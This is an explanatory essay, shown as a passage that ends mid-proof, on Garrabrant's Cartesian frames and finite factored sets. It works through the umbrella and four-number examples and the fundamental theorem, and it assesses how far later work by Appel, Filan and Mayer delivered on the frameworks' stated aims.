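# What Cartesian Frames and Finite Factored Sets Have Produced, and How They Have Been Received

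## The two frameworks and the problem they address

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets are mathematical frameworks for describing which options an agent has, what it can bring about, what it can observe, and which facts come before which. Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames in October 2020 and finite factored sets in May 2021, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He had earlier earned a doctorate in combinatorics at UCLA, according to his interviewer in the AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). That background shows in the work, since a reader can check most of the basic examples by hand.

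Both frameworks belong to agent foundations, a field that seeks a mathematical account of agents, their goals and their reasoning as groundwork for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). MIRI used the phrase "agent foundations" in the title of its first research agenda, in 2014. It calls the kind of result it hopes for "deconfusion", which means replacing muddled concepts with clear ones, before or instead of solving a stated problem.

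In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Nate Soares describes deconfusion as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity will want to subtract infinity from both sides, which doesn't work. The best mathematicians of 1700 had the same trouble. Soares could think about infinity more clearly at twenty because Georg Cantor and others had since worked out concepts that a student could learn, not because he was more talented. On this view, a result in agent foundations is supposed to give the people who build a safe AI system a clearer view of the problem, even if it contains no instructions for building one.

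### Agents outside and inside their world

The usual mathematical model of an agent is a loop in which the agent sends an action to the environment and the environment sends back an observation (and, in reinforcement learning, a reward). The agent and the environment are separate objects that affect each other only through these fixed channels.

The purest case is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every environment in a very large class, those whose own probabilities a program can approximate from below. It updates on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is used as a theoretical standard of ideal behaviour.

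Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents of this sort dualistic and illustrate them with Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei is outside the game and bigger than it. He never has to model himself, because he and the game are made of different stuff. Their other character, Emmy, lives in the world she acts on. MIRI's *Embedded Agents* (2018), an earlier online version of the same material, lists how she differs from Alexei: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as the things around her. Embedded agency is the problem of describing agents like Emmy, who have no clean boundary with the rest of the world.

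AIXI shows where the dualistic picture fails. The theorems about its good behaviour assume that the true environment belongs to the class of environments AIXI considers. AIXI itself is outside that class, since no program can approximate it in the required way. An environment containing a second AIXI is therefore also outside the class, and the theorems no longer apply, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* argues more broadly that AIXI yields a definition of rationality only because the agent is vastly larger than the world it has to learn about, a condition no agent inside the world can meet.

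The theory also treats the agent's own policy as fixed, whatever happens in the environment. An obvious repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules it applies to its observations. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers had usually assumed without proof that this repair fails. The paper gives some positive and some negative results, so researchers were still working on the problem well after Garrabrant's two frameworks appeared.

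Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four subproblems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (roughly, how an agent can trust a successor or a modified version of itself) and subsystem alignment (how to keep an agent's parts from working against the whole). Garrabrant's frameworks address a more basic problem than these four, as attempts at a vocabulary for defining options and observations without first assuming the agent-environment loop.

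### Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world in W to each pair of one agent option and one environment option. When A and E are finite, the frame can be written as a matrix with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option and a world in every cell. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) describe a frame as a generalised decision matrix in *Cartesian Frames*, a presentation for philosophers. The matrix also looks much like the table of a two-player game with the payoffs deliberately left out, since a frame describes what an agent could do and makes no claim about what it wants or will do.

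Mathematicians already knew this object as a Chu space. Garrabrant renamed it because he reads it as a description of agency, which leads to different mathematical questions.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), the slides of an introductory talk, gives a small example. An agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether the weather is rain or sun. There are four possible worlds: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun).

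| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| none | nr | ns |

A set of worlds represents a property. For instance, {ur, us} is the property that the agent has an umbrella, and {ur, nr} is the property that it rains. The agent can ensure a property if some row of the matrix lies entirely inside the set, because choosing that row guarantees the property whatever the environment does. It can prevent a property if some row lies entirely outside the set. A property is controllable if the agent can both ensure and prevent it.

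In this matrix the agent controls exactly two sets, {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, so it controls whether it has an umbrella. It does not control rain, since each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one. It can ensure some weaker properties, such as {ur, us, nr}, "umbrella or rain", but it cannot prevent that one, because ns is the only world outside the set and no row contains only ns.

In Garrabrant's sense, an agent observes a property S if it can make any of its choices depend on S. For any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent must also have an option, possibly one of the same two, that amounts to "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". If the world that results from this option has S, it is the world a₀ would have produced, and if it lacks S, it is the world a₁ would have produced.

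The agent in the first matrix fails this test for rain. If a₀ is "umbrella" and a₁ is "none", the conditional option would have to produce ur in the rain column and ns in the sun column, and no row does this. The agent observes only the trivial properties, the empty set and W itself.

Now suppose the agent can look out the window before it chooses. This gives it two more options: to carry the umbrella only if it rains, and to carry it only if the sun shines.

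| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| none | nr | ns |
| umbrella only if rain | ur | ns |
| umbrella only if sun | nr | us |

The matrix now includes the missing row. Its four rows cover every way of assigning "umbrella" or "none" to each kind of weather, so for any two rows, the matrix also contains the row that copies the first in rain and the second in sun. This makes rain observable. Besides whether it has an umbrella, the agent now also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather (the sets {ur, ns} and {nr, us}).

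The second matrix represents the agent's ability to see the weather only through which options exist. It has no separate element for a window, an eye or an incoming signal. Frames can therefore do without the input and output channels of the standard picture. One advantage is that nobody has to decide whether an agent's output is, say, the movement of its mouth or the words that come out, because both are properties that the agent may or may not control.

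These definitions imply that no property is both controllable and observable if there is at least one possible environment, a theorem that matters for what came later. To prove it, suppose the agent observes S and some column contains a world inside S (from row a₀) and a world outside S (from row a₁). Because the agent observes S, it has an option that means "a₁ if S, otherwise a₀". If this option's result in that column is inside S, it must equal the result of a₁, which is outside S. If the result is outside S, it must equal the result of a₀, which is inside. Both cases are contradictory, so every column must lie wholly inside S or wholly outside it. But if S were also controllable, one row would lie wholly inside S and another wholly outside, so every column would contain worlds both inside and outside S.

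Some consequences of this definition sound odd. An agent with only one option observes everything, because it can trivially carry out every conditional policy, while an agent whose choice alone determines which world comes about makes only trivial observations. The reverse would perhaps seem more natural. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) answers this objection by saying that in a theory of choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever a choice can depend on. That seems a fair defence, but it means that "observable" should not be read as "visible".

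A second oddity concerns agents that might never exist. If we add a third column to the umbrella matrix for a meteor that destroys the earth before the agent is born, every row of that column contains the same world m. The agent then controls nothing, because it cannot prevent any property that includes m or ensure any property that excludes m. Garrabrant handles this with an operation that restricts the environment, so that we can say the agent has control assuming no meteor strikes.

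Every Cartesian frame has an agent on one side and an environment on the other, as AIXI's loop does, so its relevance to embedded agency is not obvious. Garrabrant grants that frames adopt the basic conceit of the dualistic model, but he says the split is a way of looking at a set of worlds, W, that has no split of its own. One can put many frames on the same W. Transposing the matrix turns the environment into the agent. The worlds in W can be as coarse or as fine as one likes, and one frame's agent can be part of another's, as a sales department is part of a company. Garrabrant also defines several operations that combine frames. The boundary between agent and environment remains, but as part of the description, so one can ask which conclusions still hold when it moves.

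### From frames to causal graphs and time

The theorem that nothing is both observable and controllable suggests an order in time, in which the facts an agent can condition on seem to come before the facts it can still decide. However, the basic definitions don't include time. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the final post of Garrabrant's series, starts from the problem that pushing a button every day for five years counts as a single option, one row of the matrix. It then adds a way to represent agents that pass through time. A few months later, Garrabrant wrote that the Cartesian frame paradigm "mostly fails" to capture a meaningful notion of time. Finite factored sets are his second attempt to capture one.

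Causal graphs come from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another, and the arrows never form a cycle. Suppose that arrows run from "rain" and from "sprinkler" to "wet grass", and that nothing else connects the three. Rain and sprinkler are then statistically independent, but they become dependent if we look only at days when the grass is wet, because if it has not rained, the sprinkler must have been on. A rule called d-separation lets one read off the graph which variables are independent given which others. Pearl's insight was that one can often also work backwards from the data to the graph. The pattern of independences in the data narrows down which way the arrows point, and therefore which variables come before others.

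Garrabrant had this model in mind from the start. He summed up Cartesian frames as reasoning like Pearl's, applied to objects like those of game theory, with a motivation like Hutter's. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) sets out his objection to Pearl. Pearl's method starts from a given list of variables, but choosing those variables is much of the work. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason correctly from the wrong variables. Including every variable that can be defined on the set of possible outcomes creates another problem, because many of them are deterministic functions of one another, and the basic version of Pearl's method cannot handle this without experiments. Finite factored sets are meant to handle this case.

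### Finite factored sets

The building block is the partition, a division of a set into non-overlapping parts. A partition represents a variable, or a question about the set's elements. For example, the partition {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} of the set {0, 1, 2, 3} represents the question of whether a number is small or large, and each part is a possible answer.

A factorization of a set is a family of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element. (Garrabrant excludes partitions with a single part, which would be questions with only one answer.) A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization of it. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations:

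- {{0}, {1}, {2}, {3}} alone, a single factor that asks which number it is;
- {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} with {{0, 2}, {1, 3}}, small or large and even or odd;
- {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} with {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}, small or large and outer or inner;
- {{0, 2}, {1, 3}} with {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}, even or odd and outer or inner.

In the factorization by size and parity, only 2 is both "large" and "even", and every other combination of size and parity also picks out exactly one element. The partitions {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} and {{0}, {1, 2, 3}} do not form a factorization, because {2, 3} and {0} have no element in common, while {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} have two. A set whose size is a prime number has only the trivial factorization with a single factor. For other sizes the number of factorizations grows quickly, to 61 for six elements and 1,681 for eight. The idea seemed so natural to Garrabrant that he was surprised to find no entry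 for these numbers in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, the standard reference, and he added one in April 2021.

The central concept is the history of a partition, which is the smallest set of factors whose values determine which part an element is in. In the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, with size and parity as the factors, the history of "small or large" is the size factor alone, and the history of "even or odd" is the parity factor alone. The history of "outer or inner" contains both factors, because both are needed to determine whether a number is outer (0 or 3) or inner (1 or 2).

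Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor, as size and parity are here. One partition is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before it if the histories also differ. Size and parity are therefore each strictly before "outer or inner".

"Before" in this sense orders questions by the basic facts on which their answers depend, not by clock time, and the order depends on the chosen factorization. If one factors the same four numbers by size and by outer or inner, parity becomes the derived question and comes last. Garrabrant regards this dependence on the factorization as a strength. He gives the example of a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. One could instead describe it by an artificial property that mixes colour and number, like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". In the natural factorization,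 colour comes before the mixed property, which gives some formal content to the intuition that colour is the more basic concept. Someone who wants "before" to mean that one event leads to another may find this sense too weak.

Garrabrant also proves that X is before Y exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. Orthogonality alone therefore determines the order in time, and the remaining task is to connect orthogonality with probability.

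For that he considers only distributions that factorize over the set, meaning that the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of its parts, one from each factor. With size and parity as the factors, such a distribution comes from two independent tosses of possibly biased coins, one for size and one for parity. Size and parity are then independent whatever the biases, so their independence follows from the structure rather than from particular probabilities. Whether a number is outer or inner depends on both factors, since a small number is outer if it is even and a large number is outer if it is odd. As long as both sizes are possible, this question is independent of size only if odd and even happen to be equally likely.

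Orthogonality is meant to capture only structural independence. It also has a conditional version, for independence that holds after one has learned something. If one learns that the number is outer, so that it is 0 or 3, the histories have to be worked out again within the set {0, 3}, with an extra condition. Combining the values of the factors in the history from one element of the set with the values of all other factors from another must always give an element of the set. The size of 0 combined with the parity of 3 gives 1, which is not in {0, 3}, so a history that contains size must also contain parity. Size and parity now have the same history and are no longer orthogonal. As in the sprinkler example, two unrelated causes become linked once one knows their common effect. In general, two partitions X and Y are orthogonal given a third partition Z if their histories are disjoint within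 each part of Z.

The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets ties the two sides together. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are conditionally independent given Z in every probability distribution that factorizes over the set. In symbols, for all parts x of X, y of Y and z of Z, and for every such distribution P,

P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z).

The theorem serves the same purpose as the corresponding result about d-separation in causal graphs. Because of it, a reasoner can hope to infer orthogonality from statistics, and then temporal order from orthogonality.

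Garrabrant's proof turns each subset into a polynomial. In the four-number example, s and l stand for small and large, and e and o for even and odd. Each number becomes a product (0 becomes se, for instance) and each subset becomes the sum of its members, so "small" becomes se + so, or s(e + o), "outer" becomes se + lo, and the full set becomes (s + l)(e + o). Two partitions are orthogonal exactly when the equation above, with these polynomials in place of probabilities, holds as an identity. It does for small and even, since both sides equal se(s + l)(e + o). For small and outer, the two sides agree only if e and o are equal, as they happen to be for a fair coin. A polynomial identity must hold for all values of the letters, which is why the theorem has to cover every distribution.

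The fair coins also show a limit of the framework. When all four numbers are equally likely, any two of the questions of size, parity and outer or inner are independent, but their answers together determine the third. Orthogonality can never behave like that, because a partition orthogonal to each of two others is always orthogonal to the two taken together. Garrabrant writes that the framework offers no reasonable way to think about the uniform distribution on four elements. He calls this a major obstacle to inferring cause and effect among logical statements, a use he had hoped for. He also proved the theorem only for finite sets, and conjectured that it extends to some infinite ones.

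A factored set with two factors, one for the agent's options and one for the environment's, is in effect a Cartesian frame once it is given a function from its elements to possible worlds, except that it doesn't label which factor is the agent. More factors allow for more structure. In his talk *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), which introduced the framework to most readers, Garrabrant names a theory of embedded agents as his main strategy, and in his paper he redefines observation in terms of factored sets. For an agent to observe a fact, its choice must be orthogonal to that fact and must split into separate choices, one for each way the fact could turn out. Each of these choices must make no difference to anything the agent cares about when the fact turns out otherwise.

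The umbrella example fits this definition. If the agent can see the weather, the set needs three factors: the weather, what the agent does if it rains, and what it does if the sun shines. Each plan takes effect only in the weather it is for, so the agent observes rain, as it did in the larger matrix. The history of "the agent has an umbrella" contains all three factors, while the history of "it rains" contains only the weather, so rain is strictly before the umbrella. If the agent chooses without seeing the weather, the set has only two factors, the weather and the choice. Rain and the umbrella are then orthogonal, and neither comes before the other.

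## What was promised, and how to tell whether it was delivered

Garrabrant published his hopes for both frameworks alongside the mathematics. Some are precise enough for a proof to settle, but others, such as making researchers less confused about agency, are much harder to check, and anyone who looks only at theorems will miss them.

### The aims for Cartesian frames

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant gave three reasons for writing the series. First, he wanted to see whether he could use the mathematics to convey his new perspective on the work of other MIRI researchers. He cared more about the perspective than the mathematics. Second, he wanted collaborators, and asked mathematicians who found the material exciting to contact him. Third, he wanted people to do "normal science" with frames, meaning everyday research that takes a paradigm's foundations for granted. He wrote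 that a good outcome would be a "decent-sized group" on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where much of this research appears, who would use Cartesian frames as readily as the usual loop of actions and observations.

That is a modest audience, but Garrabrant also intended frames to supersede the loop. To do so, they would have to handle cases that the loop handles badly. One is two agents that overlap, which game theory represents poorly because it divides the world into separate players. Another is two agents that each try to decide by modelling what the other will do.

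MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) also presents frames as a successor to the loop, and points to open directions "for the field to build on". It explains MIRI's interest in such frameworks by saying that research often stalls because people view a problem through the wrong lens or lack a simple formalism for testing their intuitions. If that is right, and frames are a better lens, researchers should have started making progress on some stalled problem after 2020.

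In *Category-theory-first approaches*, part of the list of open directions that closes the series, Garrabrant calls connecting frames to logical uncertainty "a major open problem". Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out. Frames are built on possible worlds, and a false mathematical statement is not true in any of them.

The later version for philosophers widened the intended readership, so the response of academic philosophers is also relevant.

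### The aims for factored sets

Garrabrant explained the motive for factored sets in MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), a short essay he published just before the framework. He wanted to rescue the concept of time from the loops that appear in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box with money, or leaves it nearly empty, according to its forecast of what an agent will choose. Physically, the predictor acts before the agent chooses, but the forecast depends on how the agent decides, so in another sense the decision comes first. Drawing both relations in one causal graph produces a loop, which such graphs cannot contain.

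Garrabrant proposes abstraction as the solution. A coarse model of the choice comes before the filling of the box, and the fully detailed choice comes after it. Pearl's method has trouble with deterministic functions, and an arrow between the two versions of the choice in a causal graph would also run in the wrong direction, from detailed to coarse. In a factored set, the history of a coarser question is always contained in the history of a finer one, so the coarse version can never come after the detailed one.

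The announcement of Garrabrant's talk, *This Sunday, 12PM PT*, described factored sets as a proposed successor to Pearl-style causal reasoning. Garrabrant compared them in technical interest to logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. MIRI called them "one of MIRI's largest results to date". These were early judgements by the author and his employer, but they set a standard for assessing what followed.

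Garrabrant is more cautious in the last chapter of his paper, where he sorts future work into inference, infinity and embedded agency and warns that some of these avenues will very likely be dead ends. A few failures would therefore be no surprise, but it would be more damaging if nobody had tried any of these avenues.

**Inference.** These problems concern how much of the order in time one can work out from statistics. Garrabrant's simplest example has two bits, X and Y, and a third question, V, which asks whether they match. Suppose that the data show X to be independent of V, and that V can go either way. If we treat the independence as orthogonality, X must come before Y:

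1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of V.
2. X and V are orthogonal, so none of those factors is in the history of V. The history of Y therefore contains the whole history of X.
3. By the same argument with X and V exchanged, the history of Y also contains the whole history of V.
4. The history of V is not empty, because its answer is not fixed, and it shares nothing with the history of X. The history of Y is therefore strictly larger than that of X.

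Pearl's method, given only the variables X and Y, infers no order between them. Garrabrant did not know whether temporal inference is decidable, meaning whether a computer could always settle such questions about order. A conclusion counts only if it holds in every factored set that fits the data, and those sets can be arbitrarily large because they may contain distinctions that the data do not reveal. Searching through larger and larger sets can therefore refute a conclusion but never confirm it, unless there is a computable limit on how large a set must be checked.

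When a reader of *Finite Factored Sets* asked for problems in pure combinatorics, Garrabrant listed that limit first. He also suggested extending the fundamental theorem, writing a program that performs temporal inference efficiently on small examples, and finding axioms for the complete lists of orthogonality facts that can come from a factored set.

A more speculative hope was to infer time from data with no independences at all. Suppose three yes-or-no factors produce six observable outcomes. An arbitrary distribution over six outcomes has five free numbers, but one produced by three such factors has at most three. The factors can therefore produce only a small subset of the possible distributions, and the shape of that subset might reveal something about the factors.

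Garrabrant's conjecture about extending the fundamental theorem covers finitely many factors, some of which may have infinitely many possible values. He did not expect the theorem to hold with infinitely many factors, and gave a counterexample. It uses the set of all infinite strings of 0s and 1s, with one factor for each position, and two questions: whether the string is all 0s, and whether it is all 1s. In every allowed distribution the positions are independent, so at least one of these two strings has probability zero, which makes the questions independent. But the answer to each question depends on every position, so it makes little sense to call them orthogonal. Garrabrant wanted a theory of the infinite case mainly because it might describe continuous time, and perhaps offer a new way of looking at physics.

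**Embedded agency.** Besides defining observation, the paper makes a proposal about counterfactuals. In the earlier example, where the factors are size and parity, there is no single answer to what would have happened if the number 0 had been an inner number. Changing its size gives 2 and changing its parity gives 1, and both are inner. The answer is unclear because being inner depends on size and parity but does not determine either. Garrabrant suggests that this is why some counterfactuals seem clear and others do not. The chapter also lists untangling causal loops, cause and effect among logical statements, and when a simple description is a good abstraction of a complicated one.

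In his talk, Garrabrant said these applications excited him most. He wanted researchers to use factored sets wherever they now draw graphs of agents and information flow, whether or not anyone inferred such a set from data. Perhaps the easiest promise to check is in the introduction to the online series, which says that "future writing will explore embedded agency".

### Garrabrant's own doubts

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Garrabrant in 2021 how factored sets might reduce existential risk from AI. Garrabrant answered that the benefit would come mostly from reducing confusion about agency, and that he had mixed views on how useful that was. Sometimes he felt that "this isn't going to be useful and I should do something else". At other times he worked on more practical questions and got stuck on the same concepts.

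Garrabrant's example was myopia, in which an AI system optimises only for what is close at hand. Filan suggested that one could simply tell a system to care about the next ten seconds of physical time. Garrabrant replied that nobody can, in general, look at a system and tell what it is optimising for, over ten seconds or any other period. He also admitted that the example was a little off, because he had originally been thinking about counterfactuals and the agent's boundary.

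Garrabrant's strongest argument for a link to existential risk was about concepts. Individual neurons in a trained network might be like "grue", awkward mixtures of the properties the network really uses, and a theory that separates basic from derived properties might help people find the right description. Filan objected that working out which concepts are good is a different problem from working out which concepts a system uses. Garrabrant called this use a side effect of his work on embedded agency and did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics directly to networks, so the link to existential risk rested on a hope about what others might build later.

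He also acknowledged technical limits. A reader of his talk showed that the trouble with fair coins can also arise in real data. Let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether the person is older than the median. Each has probability one half, so X and Y are each independent of whether the two answers match, however closely height and age are related. The two-bit argument would therefore put height before age and age before height. Garrabrant replied that one should not use the method with such probabilities, and that Pearl's approach has a similar limit. One repair he had in mind was a "symmetric" factored set, which also records which factors or values one may swap.

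He was more likely to attempt this extension himself than any of the others he named. He hoped other people would translate the framework into category theory (the abstract study of structures and the maps between them), work out the infinite case and its uses in physics, and write programs that search for proofs of temporal order. He expected these projects to build on his definitions without changing them much.

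Garrabrant also said he still pictured a causal graph when he worked through one of his own examples. He called this a bad sign, though not a strong one, because the framework was new. He was more confused about how to define an agent than he had been before factored sets.

### Measuring the yield of conceptual research

What counts as success depends on why one thinks the research is useful. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four arguments for MIRI's kind of theoretical work. The weakest is only that the work improves our understanding of some topics relevant to safety. Under the argument from deconfusion, we also have no hope of aligning advanced AI without clearer concepts, but we don't need a precise theory. Under the third argument, the theory must be precise enough for people to build at least one AI system that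 they understand, and under the most demanding, it must predict the behaviour of any AI system.

Garrabrant's stated motives fit deconfusion best. It would be unfair to fault his frameworks for failing to predict what an arbitrary trained model will do, though his remarks about neurons justify a smaller test of that kind.

Theorems by other people are the easiest evidence to verify, since anyone with the training can check a proof. But a framework raises questions of its own, and the answers may matter only to people working on it. Someone could prove many theorems about the number of factorizations of a finite set without learning anything about agents. A theorem should count for more if it settles something on Garrabrant's list, either way, or solves a problem that people had before the frameworks existed.

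Citations by people other than the author show whether others noticed the work. Of 56 pages and comments that link to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, 14 are Garrabrant's own posts, and several more are newsletters or announcements of talks, prizes and votes. Citation counts can also be too low, because they lag behind the work, academic indexes tend to miss forum posts, and, as Rice and Manheim observe, none of the disciplines this research draws on has embraced or fully evaluated it. By late 2026, though, both frameworks had been public for more than five years, so the lag explains less than it once did.

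In 2020, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's update that it was giving up its main focus on a separate and mostly unpublished line of research. He explained that this was partly because the field works under a deadline, so slow progress can itself be a reason to stop. By that standard, a framework that produces results only after several decades may come too late for its stated purpose.

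Use in somebody else's argument is probably better evidence than a citation if the argument depends on the framework. An author can mention Cartesian frames without needing them, so a simple check is whether the argument still goes through with the frames removed. This check can miss a reader who absorbs Garrabrant's idea of control and uses it without ever writing down a matrix.

Changed decisions are closest to the purpose of the research but the hardest to trace, because most decisions have several causes. One clear case is that of Garrabrant, whose research changed direction because of Cartesian frames, though he was also their author. He told AXRP that he became dissatisfied with frames because they rely on the assumption that one can vary the agent's option and the environment's option separately. Examining that assumption led him to orthogonality, which led him to factored sets.

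Forum votes are plentiful, but they are weak evidence that an idea has been useful in research, because readers can vote for an idea that interests them without ever using it. In LessWrong's review of posts from 2020, for example, Ben Pace, who helps run the site, had forgotten the core ideas of the introduction to Cartesian frames when he first voted on it. He later raised his vote to +9 because the post captured something that seemed philosophically important to him. It had helped him see that people have more agency the more facts they treat as things they could change.

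Pace's review is also a rare written record of private use. Most people whose thinking changes in this way never say so, and there may be many more of them than anyone can count. But a defender of almost any framework could claim unrecorded influence, so it seems fair to give credit only where somebody describes what changed.

The table sets out the main aims and what would show that each was met.

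| Framework | Aim | Evidence that it was met |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian frames | Find collaborators | Joint work, or sustained work by people who had not helped to develop frames |
| Cartesian frames | Start ordinary research within the paradigm | Other people pose and settle questions about frames |
| Cartesian frames | Become as natural to a sizeable group as the input-output model | Several authors use frames unprompted on problems that are not about frames |
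| Cartesian frames | Supersede the input-output model | Frames solve a problem, for example about overlapping agents, that the older model handles badly |
| Factored sets | Make temporal inference computable and fast | A proof that it is decidable, and a program that works on small examples |
| Factored sets | Infer time and good concepts from raw data | A method recovers a known order or known variables where causal graphs fail, ideally in a trained model as well |
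| Factored sets | Extend the theory to infinite sets | A proof of the conjecture for finitely many factors, a workable definition for infinitely many, and a result about continuous time |
| Factored sets | Clarify embedded agency | The promised writing appears, and others use it to resolve a causal loop or define an agent |
| Both | Reduce existential risk through clearer concepts | Somebody working on AI safety describes a problem solved, or a decision changed, because of the frameworks |

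## Which of the promised theorems about factored sets were proved

The extension to infinite sets has advanced furthest of Garrabrant's aims for factored sets. Alex Appel and Daniel Filan worked on it in 2021, and Matthias Mayer took it up in 2023. Mayer eventually proved a version of the fundamental theorem for any number of factors, each with any number of values, and found a new proof for finite sets. Temporal inference, the subject of Garrabrant's original paper, has advanced much less.

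### Infinitely many factors

The theory depends on the history of a variable, the smallest set of factors that determines its value. With infinitely many factors, there may be no smallest set. For example, suppose the factors are the positions in an infinite string of 0s and 1s, and the variable is whether the string contains only finitely many 1s. Changing one position never changes the answer, so all the other positions together are enough to determine it. A smallest sufficient set would therefore have to leave out every position. But the empty set doesn't determine the answer, since some strings contain finitely many 1s and others infinitely many.

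Garrabrant considered defining the history as the factors that all the sufficient sets share, even if those factors are not themselves sufficient. The question of whether there are finitely many 1s would then have an empty history and be orthogonal to itself, as if it had only one possible answer. He thought this might be acceptable because Kolmogorov's zero-one law implies that if the positions are independent, the probability of finitely many 1s is either zero or one. But he preferred a definition that first merges the factors into finitely many groups, because he expected only that definition to satisfy the usual laws of conditional independence.

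In *Countably Factored Spaces* (2021), Appel, who posts as Diffractor, kept the definition that Garrabrant had passed over and instead excluded the partitions that caused trouble. The factored set has to be a compact metric space, a well-behaved space with a notion of distance. Examples are the interval from 0 to 1 and the set of infinite binary strings, where two strings count as close if they agree on a long initial stretch. Appel allows a partition only if we can shrink each part to a point and still put non-overlapping neighbourhoods around any two of the points. This implies that every part is closed, meaning that a sequence of elements in the part cannot converge to an element outside it.

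The set of strings with infinitely many 1s fails this test. A string of n 0s followed by endless 1s has infinitely many 1s, but as n grows, these strings approach the string of all 0s, which has none. Appel's rule therefore excludes the question of whether a string has finitely many 1s. It also excludes the two questions in Garrabrant's counterexample, whether a string is all 0s and whether it is all 1s.

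To see why closed parts guarantee a history, suppose that each set in a shrinking sequence of sets of positions settles some question. For any two strings s and t, the nth hybrid copies s at the positions in the nth set and t everywhere else. It has the same answer as s, because the nth set settles the question. As n grows, the hybrids approach a string that copies s only at the positions common to all the sets. If the parts are closed, this string also has the same answer as s, so the common positions settle the question too. (If s is all 1s and t is all 0s, the hybrids are the strings of the previous paragraph, where the answer changes at the limit.) The rest of the proof needs only that the factors are countable, and Appel shows that a compact metric space cannot have more than countably many.

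The restriction is severe. On infinite binary strings, it allows a yes-or-no question only if finitely many positions settle the answer. On the interval from 0 to 1, it allows no nontrivial yes-or-no questions, because the interval cannot be divided into two closed parts. If one of the factors is a temperature, we may ask what the temperature is but not whether it is above 20 degrees. Conditioning is also limited to closed sets. Questions with a continuum of answers, however, can depend on every position. For example, we may ask which number a string represents as a binary fraction. One commenter also pointed out that countably many factors are enough for something like continuous time, in which there is always another moment between any two.

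Within these limits, Appel recovered the usual laws of conditional independence and half of the fundamental theorem, namely that orthogonal variables are independent in every distribution that factorizes. Appel could not prove the converse, that variables independent in every such distribution are orthogonal. Garrabrant had proved it for finitely many factors by turning sets into polynomials and breaking these into irreducible factors. With infinitely many factors, the polynomials become uncountable sums of infinitely long products, and the algebra no longer works. Appel instead broke the sets themselves into irreducible pieces, but could not show that independence implies that the pieces match in the required way.

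Even the half that Appel proved is weaker than it looks. It uses the same equation as Garrabrant's theorem, in which every term is the probability of z or of something within z. If z is an exact value of a continuous quantity, its probability is usually zero, and the equation reduces to 0 = 0.

Appel also reports that Filan had independently extended all of Garrabrant's results to countable sets, including both halves of the fundamental theorem. A countable set can have only finitely many factors, so the polynomials become power series in finitely many variables, which are still manageable. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, supplied several essential pieces of the proof. Filan's extension covers Garrabrant's conjecture about finitely many factors only when each factor has countably many values.

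### A new proof for finite sets

LessWrong lists four posts by Mayer from 2023 under the tag *Finite Factored Sets*. The first, from July, reformulates the theory. The other three, from October and November, deal with infinite spaces. They present a counterexample, a definition of the history that avoids it, and a fundamental theorem.

Garrabrant starts with a set and looks for partitions that factor it, whereas Mayer starts with the factors, which he treats as independent sources of randomness. He builds the set from them, so each element is a list with one value for each factor. The two versions are equivalent for finite sets, but Mayer's is closer to ordinary probability theory, which also starts with independent variables and studies functions of them. In *Factored Space Models* (2024), Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues adopted Mayer's version and credited Mayer, a co-author, with a more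 elegant proof of the fundamental theorem.

The new proof replaces the factoring of polynomials with a notion of relevance. A factor is relevant to an event if we can change the event's probability by changing the distribution of that factor alone. Suppose that events A and B are independent in every distribution that factorizes. Take two such distributions, P and Q, that differ in only one factor. Let a and b be the probabilities of A and B under P, and let a′ and b′ be their probabilities under Q. The average of P and Q also factorizes, because the two differ in only one factor. A and B are therefore independent under P, under Q and under the average, so

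(a + a′)/2 · (b + b′)/2 = (ab + a′b′)/2.

Multiplying out and rearranging gives (a − a′)(b − b′) = 0, so changing P to Q leaves at least one of the probabilities of A and B unchanged.

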